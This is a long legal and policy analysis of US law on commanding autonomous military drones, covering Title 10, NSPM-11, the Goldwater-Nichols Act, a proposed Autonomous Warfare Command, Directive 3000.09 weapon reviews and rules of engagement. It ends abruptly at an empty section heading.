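Congress wrote the exception into section 162(b), so a President who uses it complies with the statute. Lawyers disagree about what would happen if Congress removed the exception. The law professor Zachary Price argues in *Congress Has Broad Power to Structure the Military* (2020) that Congress could validly require orders to pass through a named official. He relies on its powers to make rules for the armed forces and to create offices and define their duties. He accepts that the President must be able to give lawful commands and have some way of enforcing them. Under such a law, a President could still get a strike carried out, but might have to fire the Secretary first.

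The executive branch claims more power for the President. In 1996, Congress considered a ban on spending money to place US troops under United Nations control in peacekeeping operations. The Justice Department's *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996) called the ban an unconstitutional constraint on the commander in chief. The Department argued that letting the President waive the ban after reporting to Congress would not make it constitutional, because Congress may not attach conditions to a core presidential power.

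President Clinton had already vetoed a defense bill partly over a provision of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping*. Congress dropped the provision, but from 1996 it used annual spending bills to impose a milder condition, that the President's military advisers must first recommend a peacekeeping mission under foreign command. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered this condition unconstitutional as well.

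These opinions come from the President's lawyers, who have an interest in the answer, and they concern foreign commanders. A law requiring the American Secretary of Defense to approve a strike would interfere less with the President's choice of commander, but the executive branch's reasoning could still apply to it. Price's longer article, *Congress's Power over Military Offices*, quotes the executive's claim that choosing who exercises operational command is "for the President alone".

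A close historical precedent supports Price. After the Civil War, Congress distrusted President Andrew Johnson's policy toward the defeated South. To restrain him, it imposed a compulsory chain of command under which all Army orders had to go through the general of the Army, Ulysses Grant. Price acknowledges that the laws of this period came close to stripping Johnson of command, and that some courts and scholars treat them as dangerous anomalies. A lawyer for the President could cite the same history as an example of what the Constitution forbids.

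His evidence from the two world wars is less dramatic but may be more useful. In each war, Congress passed a law that let the President reassign duties among executive officers and that expired six months after the war ended. If Presidents already had this power as commander in chief, the laws would have been unnecessary. But Congress may have passed them only to remove doubt, so they are better evidence of what Congress believed about its own power than of what the Constitution allows.

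Prakash's *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause* gives Price some support, concluding that commanders in chief were "neither uncommon nor autonomous" when the Constitution was written. Congress has also recently required the President and the Secretary together to authorize certain offensive cyber operations. Price probably has the better argument about a law that merely names an American official through whom orders must pass. The argument weakens as such a law comes closer to giving that official a veto, because the President would then no longer direct the forces.

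Naming an official may also achieve little if the President can control what that official does. Just Security's *How Congress Can Regulate Military Promotions After Trump v. Slaughter* argues that Congress can reserve decisions about promotion lists to a particular official. It acknowledges that a President may then claim to be acting on the Secretary's recommendation, but finds some value in making the President take public responsibility. The same would be true of a drone strike that needed the Secretary's approval.

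### Whether anyone must stand between the commander and the drones

Suppose the head of Central Command does without the air general and the squadron. He enters the order from headquarters into a program that assigns each of the hundred drones its target and launches them. Does Title 10 forbid this?

Section 164 requires the combatant commander to be an officer, and its requirements for training and past service make sense only for a person. Under section 164(e), an officer may take charge of a command directly below the combatant commander only with that commander's agreement, unless the Secretary waives this requirement in the national interest. The rule governs who fills these posts, but it does not require the posts to exist, and it does not apply to lower levels of command.

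Two other provisions require human officers. Each combatant command must have a staff, and officers from every service with significant forces in the command must fill the staff's positions of responsibility. The combatant command whose area includes the United States must also have at least one deputy commander from the reserves or with a qualifying background in the Space Force, unless its commander has such a background. These officers would probably know about a strike, and some might object to it. But Congress did not require an order to pass through them. The staff exists "to assist the commander", who can act without its agreement.

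None of the sections discussed here requires a human subordinate between the combatant commander and the weapon, but their wording could be read to assume one. Section 164(d) makes the commanders of assigned forces responsible to the combatant commander, and section 164(c) lets the combatant commander assign command functions to "subordinate commanders", with no mention of machines. On that reading, a program cannot hold command authority.

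That is probably right, but it does not add a second person to the chain. If the program has no command authority, the combatant commander has kept all of it and is responsible for everything the drones do. The drones and the program are then equipment, which section 164(c) lets the commander employ as he "considers necessary". Other rules may still require human involvement. For example, Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it is a Department policy that the executive branch can revise.

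Congress could amend section 164 to require a minimum number of people in each drone unit, but it should expect a constitutional objection. Price reports that the Justice Department told Congress in 2017 that it objected to required "manning levels" for certain units, citing a pre-Civil War attorney general's opinion. A dispute over manning levels was mostly about the size of a unit when forces needed crews, but for an autonomous force it could determine whether anyone besides the commander takes part in an attack.

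### The definition in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, comes closer than Title 10 to describing the chain of command as a chain of people. It defines the chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". Under this definition, a program cannot be part of the chain because it is not an individual.

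The definition applies only "for the purposes of this memorandum", where the term has little effect. It appears in the opening statement of purpose and in the order to update the directive, which tells the Secretary to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum does not specify which officials must form the chain or set a minimum number. The President, the Secretary and the head of Central Command are a succession of individuals, so they meet the definition. If the commander alone then sends the hundred drones to attack, the drones still count as respecting the chain of command.

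The words "lawful objective" in the memorandum's definition of a chain of command could matter more. An order to keep Congress from meeting would have no lawful objective, so the people passing it down would not be a chain of command under that definition, and AI systems would have no chain to respect. But the memorandum does not assign anyone to decide whether an objective is lawful before a system acts. The definition also does not cover the means used to reach the objective. If the missile battery is a lawful target, the strike has a lawful objective even if the drones attack it unlawfully.

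NSPM-11 would also keep a supplier from stopping an operation it judged unlawful. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American personnel depend. Under this policy, an engineer who believed the drones were about to be used for an unlawful purpose should have no way to turn them off.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" only for a limited set of duties, which concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That offers little protection if an improper order comes from the top of the chain.

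No one outside the executive branch can enforce the definition. The memorandum disclaims any right "enforceable at law or in equity", so a soldier or the family of someone killed in a strike could not sue on the ground that the chain contained too few individuals. It also does not change the powers that statutes give department heads. It still has force within the executive branch, because the Secretary must carry out the President's instructions or risk dismissal. The President can replace those instructions at any time, as NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration.

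The definition therefore binds the President's subordinates but not the President, and only for as long as the President wants it to. Any requirement for a second person would have to come from elsewhere, such as the revised directive, which could specify who must approve a weapon or an attack.

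## The Goldwater-Nichols Act and a combatant command for autonomous warfare

The short operational chain of command in Title 10 dates largely from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Congress passed the Act after a series of failures in which several headquarters had a say in an operation and none was clearly in charge. It put the combatant commanders in charge of operations and left the military departments to recruit, train and equip forces. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose head might do both jobs for drones and other robotic weapons.

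### Divided command before 1986

The Second World War convinced President Truman that the services had to work together more closely, but others feared that a powerful central staff would threaten civilian control. McInnis (2020) describes the resulting compromise in *Defense Primer Commanding U.S. Military Operations*, a Congressional Research Service briefing. The heads of the services and a chairman formed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which advised but did not command. Individual service chiefs also administered particular combatant commands, which let them influence operations. Congress took the military departments out of the operational chain of command in 1958, but the Department of Defense kept routing orders through the Joint Chiefs, and each service still controlled the money, supplies and careers of its own people in the field.

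In April 1980, President Carter sent a force to rescue American hostages in Tehran. Air Force planes carried Army commandos to a desert landing site, where they were to transfer to Navy helicopters flown mostly by Marines. The plan needed six working helicopters. Eight set out, but dust and mechanical faults left only five fit to continue, so Carter called off the mission. During the withdrawal, a helicopter hit a transport plane, and eight servicemen died. A review group under Admiral James Holloway criticized the improvised organization of the force, which had never held a full rehearsal, and found that command relationships below the task force commander were unclear. The military had no permanent joint headquarters to prepare such a mission. A team that had trained together might have coped better with the dust.

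The bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983, which killed 241 American service members, exposed a different weakness. So many headquarters were responsible for the Marines that none made sure they were safe. Orders went from European Command through a naval headquarters, a fleet and an amphibious task force before they reached the colonel ashore. A commission under retired Admiral Robert Long blamed the colonel for poor security and the headquarters above him for failing to supervise it.

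Two days after the bombing, American forces invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada. They won within days, but Army and Marine units fought in separate sectors with no single commander on land, and some soldiers could not radio Navy ships for gunfire. Loyalty to a service could also obstruct a joint commander. Norman Schwarzkopf, an Army general on the operation's staff, recalled in his memoirs that a Marine colonel at first refused to carry Army troops in Marine helicopters.

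### What the Act changed

Goldwater-Nichols removed the service chiefs from the conduct of operations. It wrote today's default operational chain into statute, so orders no longer needed to pass through the Joint Chiefs as a body. The chiefs continued to prepare forces and give advice.

The Act also gave combatant commanders powers to match their responsibilities. They could organize their forces, direct training and supply, and have a say in choosing and removing subordinates. Under these rules, the head of European Command could have shortened the chain of command to the Marines in Beirut and set their security measures himself.

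The Chairman gained the most influence. Before 1986 the Joint Chiefs gave advice collectively and tried to agree, so civilians often received recommendations limited to what every service would accept. The Act made the Chairman the principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary of Defense, and put the Joint Staff under him. He may give his own opinion, but must also present the views of any chief who disagrees.

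A less famous provision made the civilian secretary's office in each military department, not the uniformed staff, responsible for acquisition. An officer who wanted a new weapon would therefore need civilians in his own department to buy it.

### Whether the Act weakened civilian control

The historian Richard Kohn argued in *Out of Control* (1994), and again in 2002, that the Act had strengthened the uniformed leadership at civilians' expense. When the chiefs disagreed, a Secretary could choose among them, but a single Chairman with a capable staff could present one military position that would be politically damaging to reject. Kohn's main example was Colin Powell, Chairman from 1989 to 1993, who argued publicly against military intervention in Bosnia while the government was still debating it.

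James Locher, who worked on the legislation for the Senate Armed Services Committee, defended it in *Victory on the Potomac* (2002). He argued that the services had been the main obstacle to civilian control. Vague, unanimous advice gave a Secretary little help in overruling them, and the Act gave the Secretary an adviser who had no duty to defend one service's budget. Locher also regarded stronger civilian authority as one of the Act's purposes, not as something Congress had given up for efficiency.

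Both may be right, since Kohn was concerned with officers' influence over policy and Locher with the Secretary's ability to manage the Department. But Powell's example is weak evidence about the statute, because he had been national security adviser and was very popular after the 1991 Gulf War, while President Clinton had little standing on military matters. Under the same law, Donald Rumsfeld dominated his Chairmen a decade later. The Act gave a Chairman the means to challenge civilians, but his ability to use them depended heavily on who the civilians were.

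Neither man was writing about machines, and their dispute does not cover what the Act means for automated forces. The Act reduced the number of offices between the President and the force. Service chiefs who handled an operational order could question it, slow it down or at least find out about it. Losing them mattered little to institutional control as long as thousands of people further down still had to cooperate. If software replaces many of those people, the chain will have few people at the bottom as well as few offices at the top. The old arrangement was a poor safeguard, since the chiefs mostly used their position to protect their services, and the confusion it caused led to deaths.

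### Section 917 and Project Agincourt

In June 2026, before Hegseth announced his command for robotic weapons, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a separate one in section 917 of its version of the annual defense authorization bill. A four-star officer would lead this Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Committee staff quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) traced the proposal to Replicator, a Biden-era program to field large numbers of drones. They thought Replicator had bought drones without a coherent way to form them into units and deliver them to combatant commanders. They expected the new command to hand the job of preparing such units to the services "sometime in the future".

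The command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, with a component command from each service, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its buying powers would be limited. The provision gives the Pentagon the option to create the command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

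On September 30, Hegseth told troops at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, that "at my direction, we are announcing the creation of Autonomous Warfare Command", according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. His memorandum of the same day only set up a one-year effort to prepare the command. He named it Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, took leave to lead the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. They run it from the Department's procurement office for unmanned systems and report directly to Hegseth.

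The services began to reorganize at once. An October 1 memo directed the Army to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). Two weeks later, Hegseth said every service would also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

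West and Strasiser set deadlines for the project in a one-page memo issued on November 30 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon was to instruct the services on robotics careers by December 4, consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31, and send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The command should reach "initial operational capability", when it can begin some of its work, by October 1, 2027. West and Strasiser added that the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not pass legislation.

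### The 2027 defense bill

Section 917 was still a proposal when the memo went out. The Senate committee had approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. The full House had passed a separate version in July by 216 to 212, a largely party-line vote according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). According to National Law Review, only the Senate version contained section 917, so the provision would have to survive negotiations between the chambers.

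Congress was still negotiating the final text of the authorization bill on November 28, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). The dispute over total defense spending had slowed the bill. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the committee, expected Congress to settle the authorization and spending bills together. The government faced a shutdown on December 11 without new funding. The authorization bill dies if this Congress does not finish it before its term ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

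### What "service-like authorities" would combine

Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains the phrase as control over people, money and procurement, as well as forces in operations. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he spoke of fusing procurement with operations so that the people who fight with a system and the engineers who build it can adapt it quickly.

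This would join the administrative and operational chains that Goldwater-Nichols kept apart. Suppose the Air Force has bought a hundred drones whose software recognizes missile launchers, and the head of Central Command wants it to recognize trucks too. He would ordinarily have to ask the Air Force, and its civilian acquisition officials and testers could ask him why. With full service-like powers, the head of Autonomous Warfare Command could write the requirement, pay the company for the new software and run the operational tests. The Department's other reviews might still apply, but no separate military department would have to agree.

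Such an arrangement has advantages. Drone software may need changes within days when an enemy alters its jamming, and a commander who depends on the software has good reason to test it honestly. Congress would also know whom to question if the drones failed. But the commander would also have a motive to approve the settings most useful to his own operations, and fewer outsiders would see them. The change would also move purchasing power from civilian secretaries' offices to a general or admiral, which is close to what worried Kohn. The Vanguard USA, citing Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Hegseth as saying that civilians can provide urgency but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures".

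It is unclear whether the commander would also order attacks. In July the Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) quoted section 917 as giving the commander authority over "all functions" relating to these systems, including "operational employment through other combatant commands". This could mean that the new command prepares drone units and Central Command directs them in battle, or that the new commander directs the drones through Central Command. Under the first reading, a second four-star officer would have to cooperate in a strike, while the second reading would leave that officer little to decide.

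### Special Operations Command as a precedent

One combatant command, Special Operations Command, already has some of the powers of a military service. Congress ordered its creation later in 1986, with the failed hostage rescue in Iran still in mind, and section 167 of Title 10 now governs it. Its commander trains special operations forces, prepares their budget and buys equipment specific to their work. A joint command with its own budget therefore has a precedent and is not obviously incompatible with civilian control.

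Section 167 limits the combination. A special operations mission falls under the commander of the region where it takes place unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise. The command buys specialized equipment, but the services still provide ordinary weapons, aircraft and bases. In 2016 Congress also added a civilian, the assistant secretary of defense for special operations, to the command's administrative chain. Unless the President changes that chain, the commander answers to this official on matters such as resources and equipment.

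The limit on equipment would restrain a command for autonomous warfare less than it restrains Special Operations Command. Special operations equipment is a small part of what the services buy, but autonomy could spread to most kinds of weapon, so the new command's authority over equipment would have no obvious limit. Special Operations Command also prepares people, who can refuse an unlawful mission no matter how their commander obtained their equipment, while a drone unit might have few people who could refuse. A statute for the new command would therefore need a civilian in the administrative chain and a separate commander for operations more than section 167 did.

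### Whether the Secretary can proceed without Congress

The November memo's claim about delegation is partly correct. Section 161 already lets the President create a new combatant command, as National Law Review points out, although Vincent writes that doing so requires statutory authorization. Because that power belongs to the President, Hegseth's announcement could not create the command by itself.

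The Secretary can also delegate many of his own powers within the Department, and the memo's claim is limited to "available" powers, meaning those he already has. He could let the new commander sign certain contracts or set priorities for testing. He could not delegate a power that Congress has given only to someone else, or create a budget line for the command to spend from. National Law Review concludes that budget and buying powers like those of Special Operations Command may require legislation. Congress used statutes to give such powers to that command and, later, to Cyber Command.

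A four-star commander would also need Senate confirmation. The Pentagon planned to send Trump a name by January 7, so the vote would probably take place under the new Democratic majority.

Money may be the harder obstacle. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up funds were to come from a budget reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt, although it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The administration requested $53.6 billion in that bill to expand drone production. Senate appropriators proposed $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them in the regular spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The two figures cover different things, but a commander who had to borrow authority and received only a fraction of the money could buy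 far less than Hegseth described.

A President and Secretary could still assemble a working command from existing powers. It would be easier to undo than a statutory command because a later Secretary could withdraw the delegations. It would also lack any limits Congress might have set by statute, such as a rule that regional commanders direct its missions. If Congress does nothing, it may keep the command from growing large but gain no say in how it works.

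### The critics' case

Most public criticism has concerned cost and efficiency, not civilian control. In a Common Dreams article, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute notes that Hegseth wants to cut the number of four-star officers by 20 percent and would now be adding one. The Pentagon had also considered reducing its combatant commands from 11 to 8. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a group that favors a more restrained foreign policy, expects the headquarters to duplicate functions and leadership found elsewhere. The Army's new command and the planned service components make her objection more plausible, although the new headquarters could also rely on them to avoid doing everything itself. The critics do not estimate the cost.

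They also doubt that the command would keep to its original task or ever close. Logan predicts that it would act as "a sales team for robotics". Joint Forces Command did close in 2011, but Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, argues that functions tend to move elsewhere when a headquarters shuts. He thinks the new command's staff and functions would outlast its headquarters too, which casts doubt on the Senate staff's plan to hand work back to the services later.

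The Air & Space Forces Association objects to organizing a command around a type of equipment. It argues that the people who design crewed aircraft should also design the drones that will fly with them. It quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general at the affiliated Mitchell Institute, who warns that a separate command would create a "seam" between the drones and the commander responsible for the battle. The Association and the Institute both have an interest in the outcome. The Association speaks for the Air Force, which could lose control of programs, and Common Dreams notes that weapons contractors help fund the Institute. Their practical concern is still serious, because a regional commander who must negotiate for drones during a battle may get them too late.

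The same division between the commands could, however, be useful for institutional control. If Autonomous Warfare Command supplied the drones and Central Command had to agree to use them, a President who wanted an improper strike would need two senior officers to cooperate. Letting the new commander use the drones directly would remove the delay that Deptula fears, but the President would then need only one senior officer to cooperate.

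## What the senior officials named in Directive 3000.09 approve

Title 10 does not require a second person between a combatant commander and an autonomous weapon. However, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before the military fields them.

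### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it fits an exemption, and the exemptions depend on how the Department intends to use the weapon. They cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one
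- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Except for semi-autonomous weapons, the exempt weapons must be for use against objects, not people. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is exempt if a sailor can stop it, but it loses the exemption if it is set to fire at swimmers. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

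The directive's glossary limits which weapons count as semi-autonomous. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". An operator who sends a drone to hunt any tank of that model has therefore not selected its targets, and the drone counts as autonomous.

The 2023 text also dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. This changed little, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The glossary's definition could matter for command software, because a program that picks targets for a hundred drones is not an operator. On that reading, the drones would no longer be working as semi-autonomous weapons, and the Department would have to review their use with the program even if it did not count the program itself as a weapon.

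### A loitering munition in the flowchart

Suppose the Air Force wants a munition that flies to an area 20 kilometers square, searches it for up to an hour and attacks any mobile missile launcher it recognizes, with nobody supervising it after launch. Under the directive's flowchart, this weapon needs senior review. It is not semi-autonomous, because the operator chooses only an area and a type of target, and it is not a supervised defensive weapon. It also uses lethal force, and no earlier approval covers it.

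The Air Force sends its request to the office of the Under Secretary for Policy. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and representatives of the Joint Staff and the under secretaries supports the officials who decide. They have to verify different things at each stage:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
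| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and doctrine allow it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards work, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

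If the officials do not approve, the flowchart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the weapon. The Air Force cannot avoid the approval required before fielding by calling the munition a prototype, because "fielding" covers any operational use, however the Department acquired the weapon. It might avoid the approval required before development by buying a finished product. The directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the Department develops and then fields, so a munition that a company developed with its own money would apparently need only the approval for fielding, after the company had settled the design.

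Approval lasts until the weapon changes substantially. If Central Command later wanted the munition to attack trucks as well as launchers, it could need both approvals again. This would apply even to an Autonomous Warfare Command that wrote and bought its own software. But the directive doesn't specify how to measure whether a change is substantial, and the organization that wants the change decides whether to submit it for review. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. The directive requires an organization to document any exemption it claims, but doesn't require it to document a claim that a change is minor.

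The Air Force could also avoid senior review by requiring an operator to confirm each launcher. The munition, much like Anduril's Altius drones, would then be semi-autonomous in its intended use, even if its software could attack without confirmation. A commander could not lawfully drop the confirmation step on his own, because the directive forbids combatant commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. Enforcing that rule still depends on someone noticing that the commander has changed a setting.

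The Deputy Secretary of Defense, a civilian, can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four reviewing officials requests it. That single decision replaces all the approvals. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department has not specified what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government called "appropriate" a "flexible" term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate.

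Some flexibility is reasonable because a gun defending a ship may have only seconds to fire, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. The imagined munition spends an hour searching, which leaves time to ask a person for approval.

The directive specifies some of what the standard requires. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. A munition without a radio link, like the Russian drone that apparently chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, could not request input, so it would have to break off. The weapon's controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself, and operators must be trained in the weapon's limits.

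The standard does not specify how many people must exercise judgment, how senior they must be, or how long before the attack they may exercise it. An officer who studies the search area, finds no civilian vehicles that resemble launchers, and sends the munition might satisfy it. It is less clear whether he would if he had studied the area a week earlier.

Practice may also change what counts as appropriate. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and possibly "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of present systems, but the doctrine concerns future ones. Reviewers judge a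 weapon partly by its doctrine and training, so if human monitoring becomes normal in doctrine, they may accept it as enough without any amendment to the directive.

### What the approvals secure

The officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, not each attack. Once they have approved a munition, a commander can launch it repeatedly without consulting them, but must follow the rules of engagement and use it in a way consistent with its testing and approval. If the officials approved it for deserts abroad, launching it over an American city would probably need a new approval, which gives them some say over an extreme misuse.

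Mostly, though, the officials verify that the weapon does what its commander intends. They check that it stays within the intended time and area, that its design accounts for risks to bystanders "consistent with commander and operator intent", and that it is protected against unauthorized interference. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including excessive harm to others. If a President unlawfully ordered an attack on a courthouse and the munition destroyed exactly that building, the weapon would have worked as intended. Senior review therefore does more to ensure obedience than institutional control.

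The legal review is broader because it must cover domestic as well as international law. But it concerns acquiring or modifying the weapon, and a person can use a lawful weapon to carry out an unlawful order.

Senior review has strengths as a check on which weapons enter the arsenal. The directive names three approvers at each stage and has no provision for two to outvote the third. Across both stages, the approvers are three civilians and one military officer, so neither civilians nor the military can approve a weapon alone unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver. They decide before a crisis, without the pressure of a pending strike. Their review also draws on test results, training plans and legal opinions that a later investigator or congressional committee can demand. An official who has signed cannot easily blame someone else if the weapon proves unsafe.

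As late as 2019, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet had to go through the review process in the 2012 version, so CSIS's description of that process as "incredibly rigorous" fits the written procedure better than its record. The rigor of the review also depends on staff. The approvers must verify that any AI in a weapon meets the Department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's account of a Government Accountability Office report. Four of the ten project officials surveyed for the report said their requirements did not align with the Department's responsible-AI tenets. The survey was not limited to weapons that need senior review, but it suggests that the approvers may have to rely on work that project teams have not done.

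Superiors can also pressure the approvers. The Department can change its own directive, the approvers all work under the Secretary, and the President can remove the civilians among them. An under secretary's refusal to approve a weapon may therefore delay it only until a successor takes over.

A September 2026 memorandum on defenses against drones shows how a Secretary can make refusal harder without dismissing anyone. Hegseth told lawyers to complete their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. The article mentions no such duty for approvals. A commander under drone attack has good reason to want quick answers, and many of these defenses would be exempt from senior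 review anyway. If the Department applied the same rule to long-range munitions, however, officials would have to explain why they rejected a weapon but not why they approved one.

### What Congress and the public learn

Congress has not put senior review into law, but it requires the Department to report on it in three ways, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The Secretary must also report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense authorization act for 2026 added the third requirement, which is to notify Congress of waivers.

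The first annual report was due by December 31, 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The reports may include a classified annex, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The waiver law, also in AGORA, gives the Secretary 30 days after a waiver to send Congress the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The directive itself does not require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons.

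None of these laws requires Congress's consent. With a waiver, the Air Force could use the imagined munition for four weeks before Congress heard of it. The annual report covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so it might also omit a weapon that a service had wrongly classified as semi-autonomous.

The public does not know how many weapons have gone through senior review. Breaking Defense, a defense news site, reported the 2019 statement that none had needed it, and inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Department had waived the review. After the 2023 revision, it was still unclear whether any weapon had completed review. In December 2024, DefenseScoop found officials "tight-lipped" about particular weapons and the outcomes of their reviews. The Congressional Research Service briefing of March 2026, nearly three months after the first annual report was due, describes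 the reporting requirement but does not give the number of approvals.

### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Department until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No update had appeared publicly by early December, and Vincent's December 2 article on Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention one. The Department may have revised the policy without publishing it, though it would still have to notify Congress. If it has not revised the policy, the officials named in the 2023 directive keep their approval roles, because NSPM-11 did not cancel that directive.

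In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. The memorandum does not mention senior review, so it is uncertain who would approve weapons under a new version of the directive. The Department could keep the present approvers, reduce their number or give the decision to a military commander. The White House told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also demanded "rigorous" testing.

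Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned Hegseth in June against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He asked six questions, five of which his office published (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). Those five concern friendly fire, enemy efforts to cause incidents, civilians in host countries, briefings for allies and the staff assigned to prevent civilian harm, but not who would approve a weapon. The Department could therefore answer all five to his satisfaction and still replace the several approvals with one.

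Three days after the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by statute. The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee. If it became law, the Department could no longer relax those requirements by rewriting its own directive.

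## Rules of engagement and who may change them

After senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for service, rules of engagement govern how commanders use it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes these rules as official directives on when, where, how and against whom the military may use force, always within the laws of war. The Secretary of Defense approves the basic set, called the Standing Rules of Engagement, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs publishes it.

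The latest public version of the standing rules of engagement appears to be the Chairman's Instruction 3121.01B of June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy, with the classified parts blacked out, in response to a freedom-of-information request. Just Security notes that the standing rules first appeared in 1994 and that updates have been infrequent.

### Self-defense and mission rules

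The standing rules separate self-defense from force used to accomplish a mission. A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or designated people and property. Force that directly impedes an American mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, but "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". People at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, based on all the facts they know at the time.

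Mission rules can permit American troops to attack an enemy force without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, once the proper authority has declared that force hostile.

Abroad, the standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has reserved or restricted it. A separate set of rules covers most military operations inside the United States, where a commander needs the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic those rules do not already allow. A commander would therefore probably need the Secretary's approval to post armed drones around the Capitol, but might not need it to use them off a foreign coast.

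### How a commander obtains a supplemental measure

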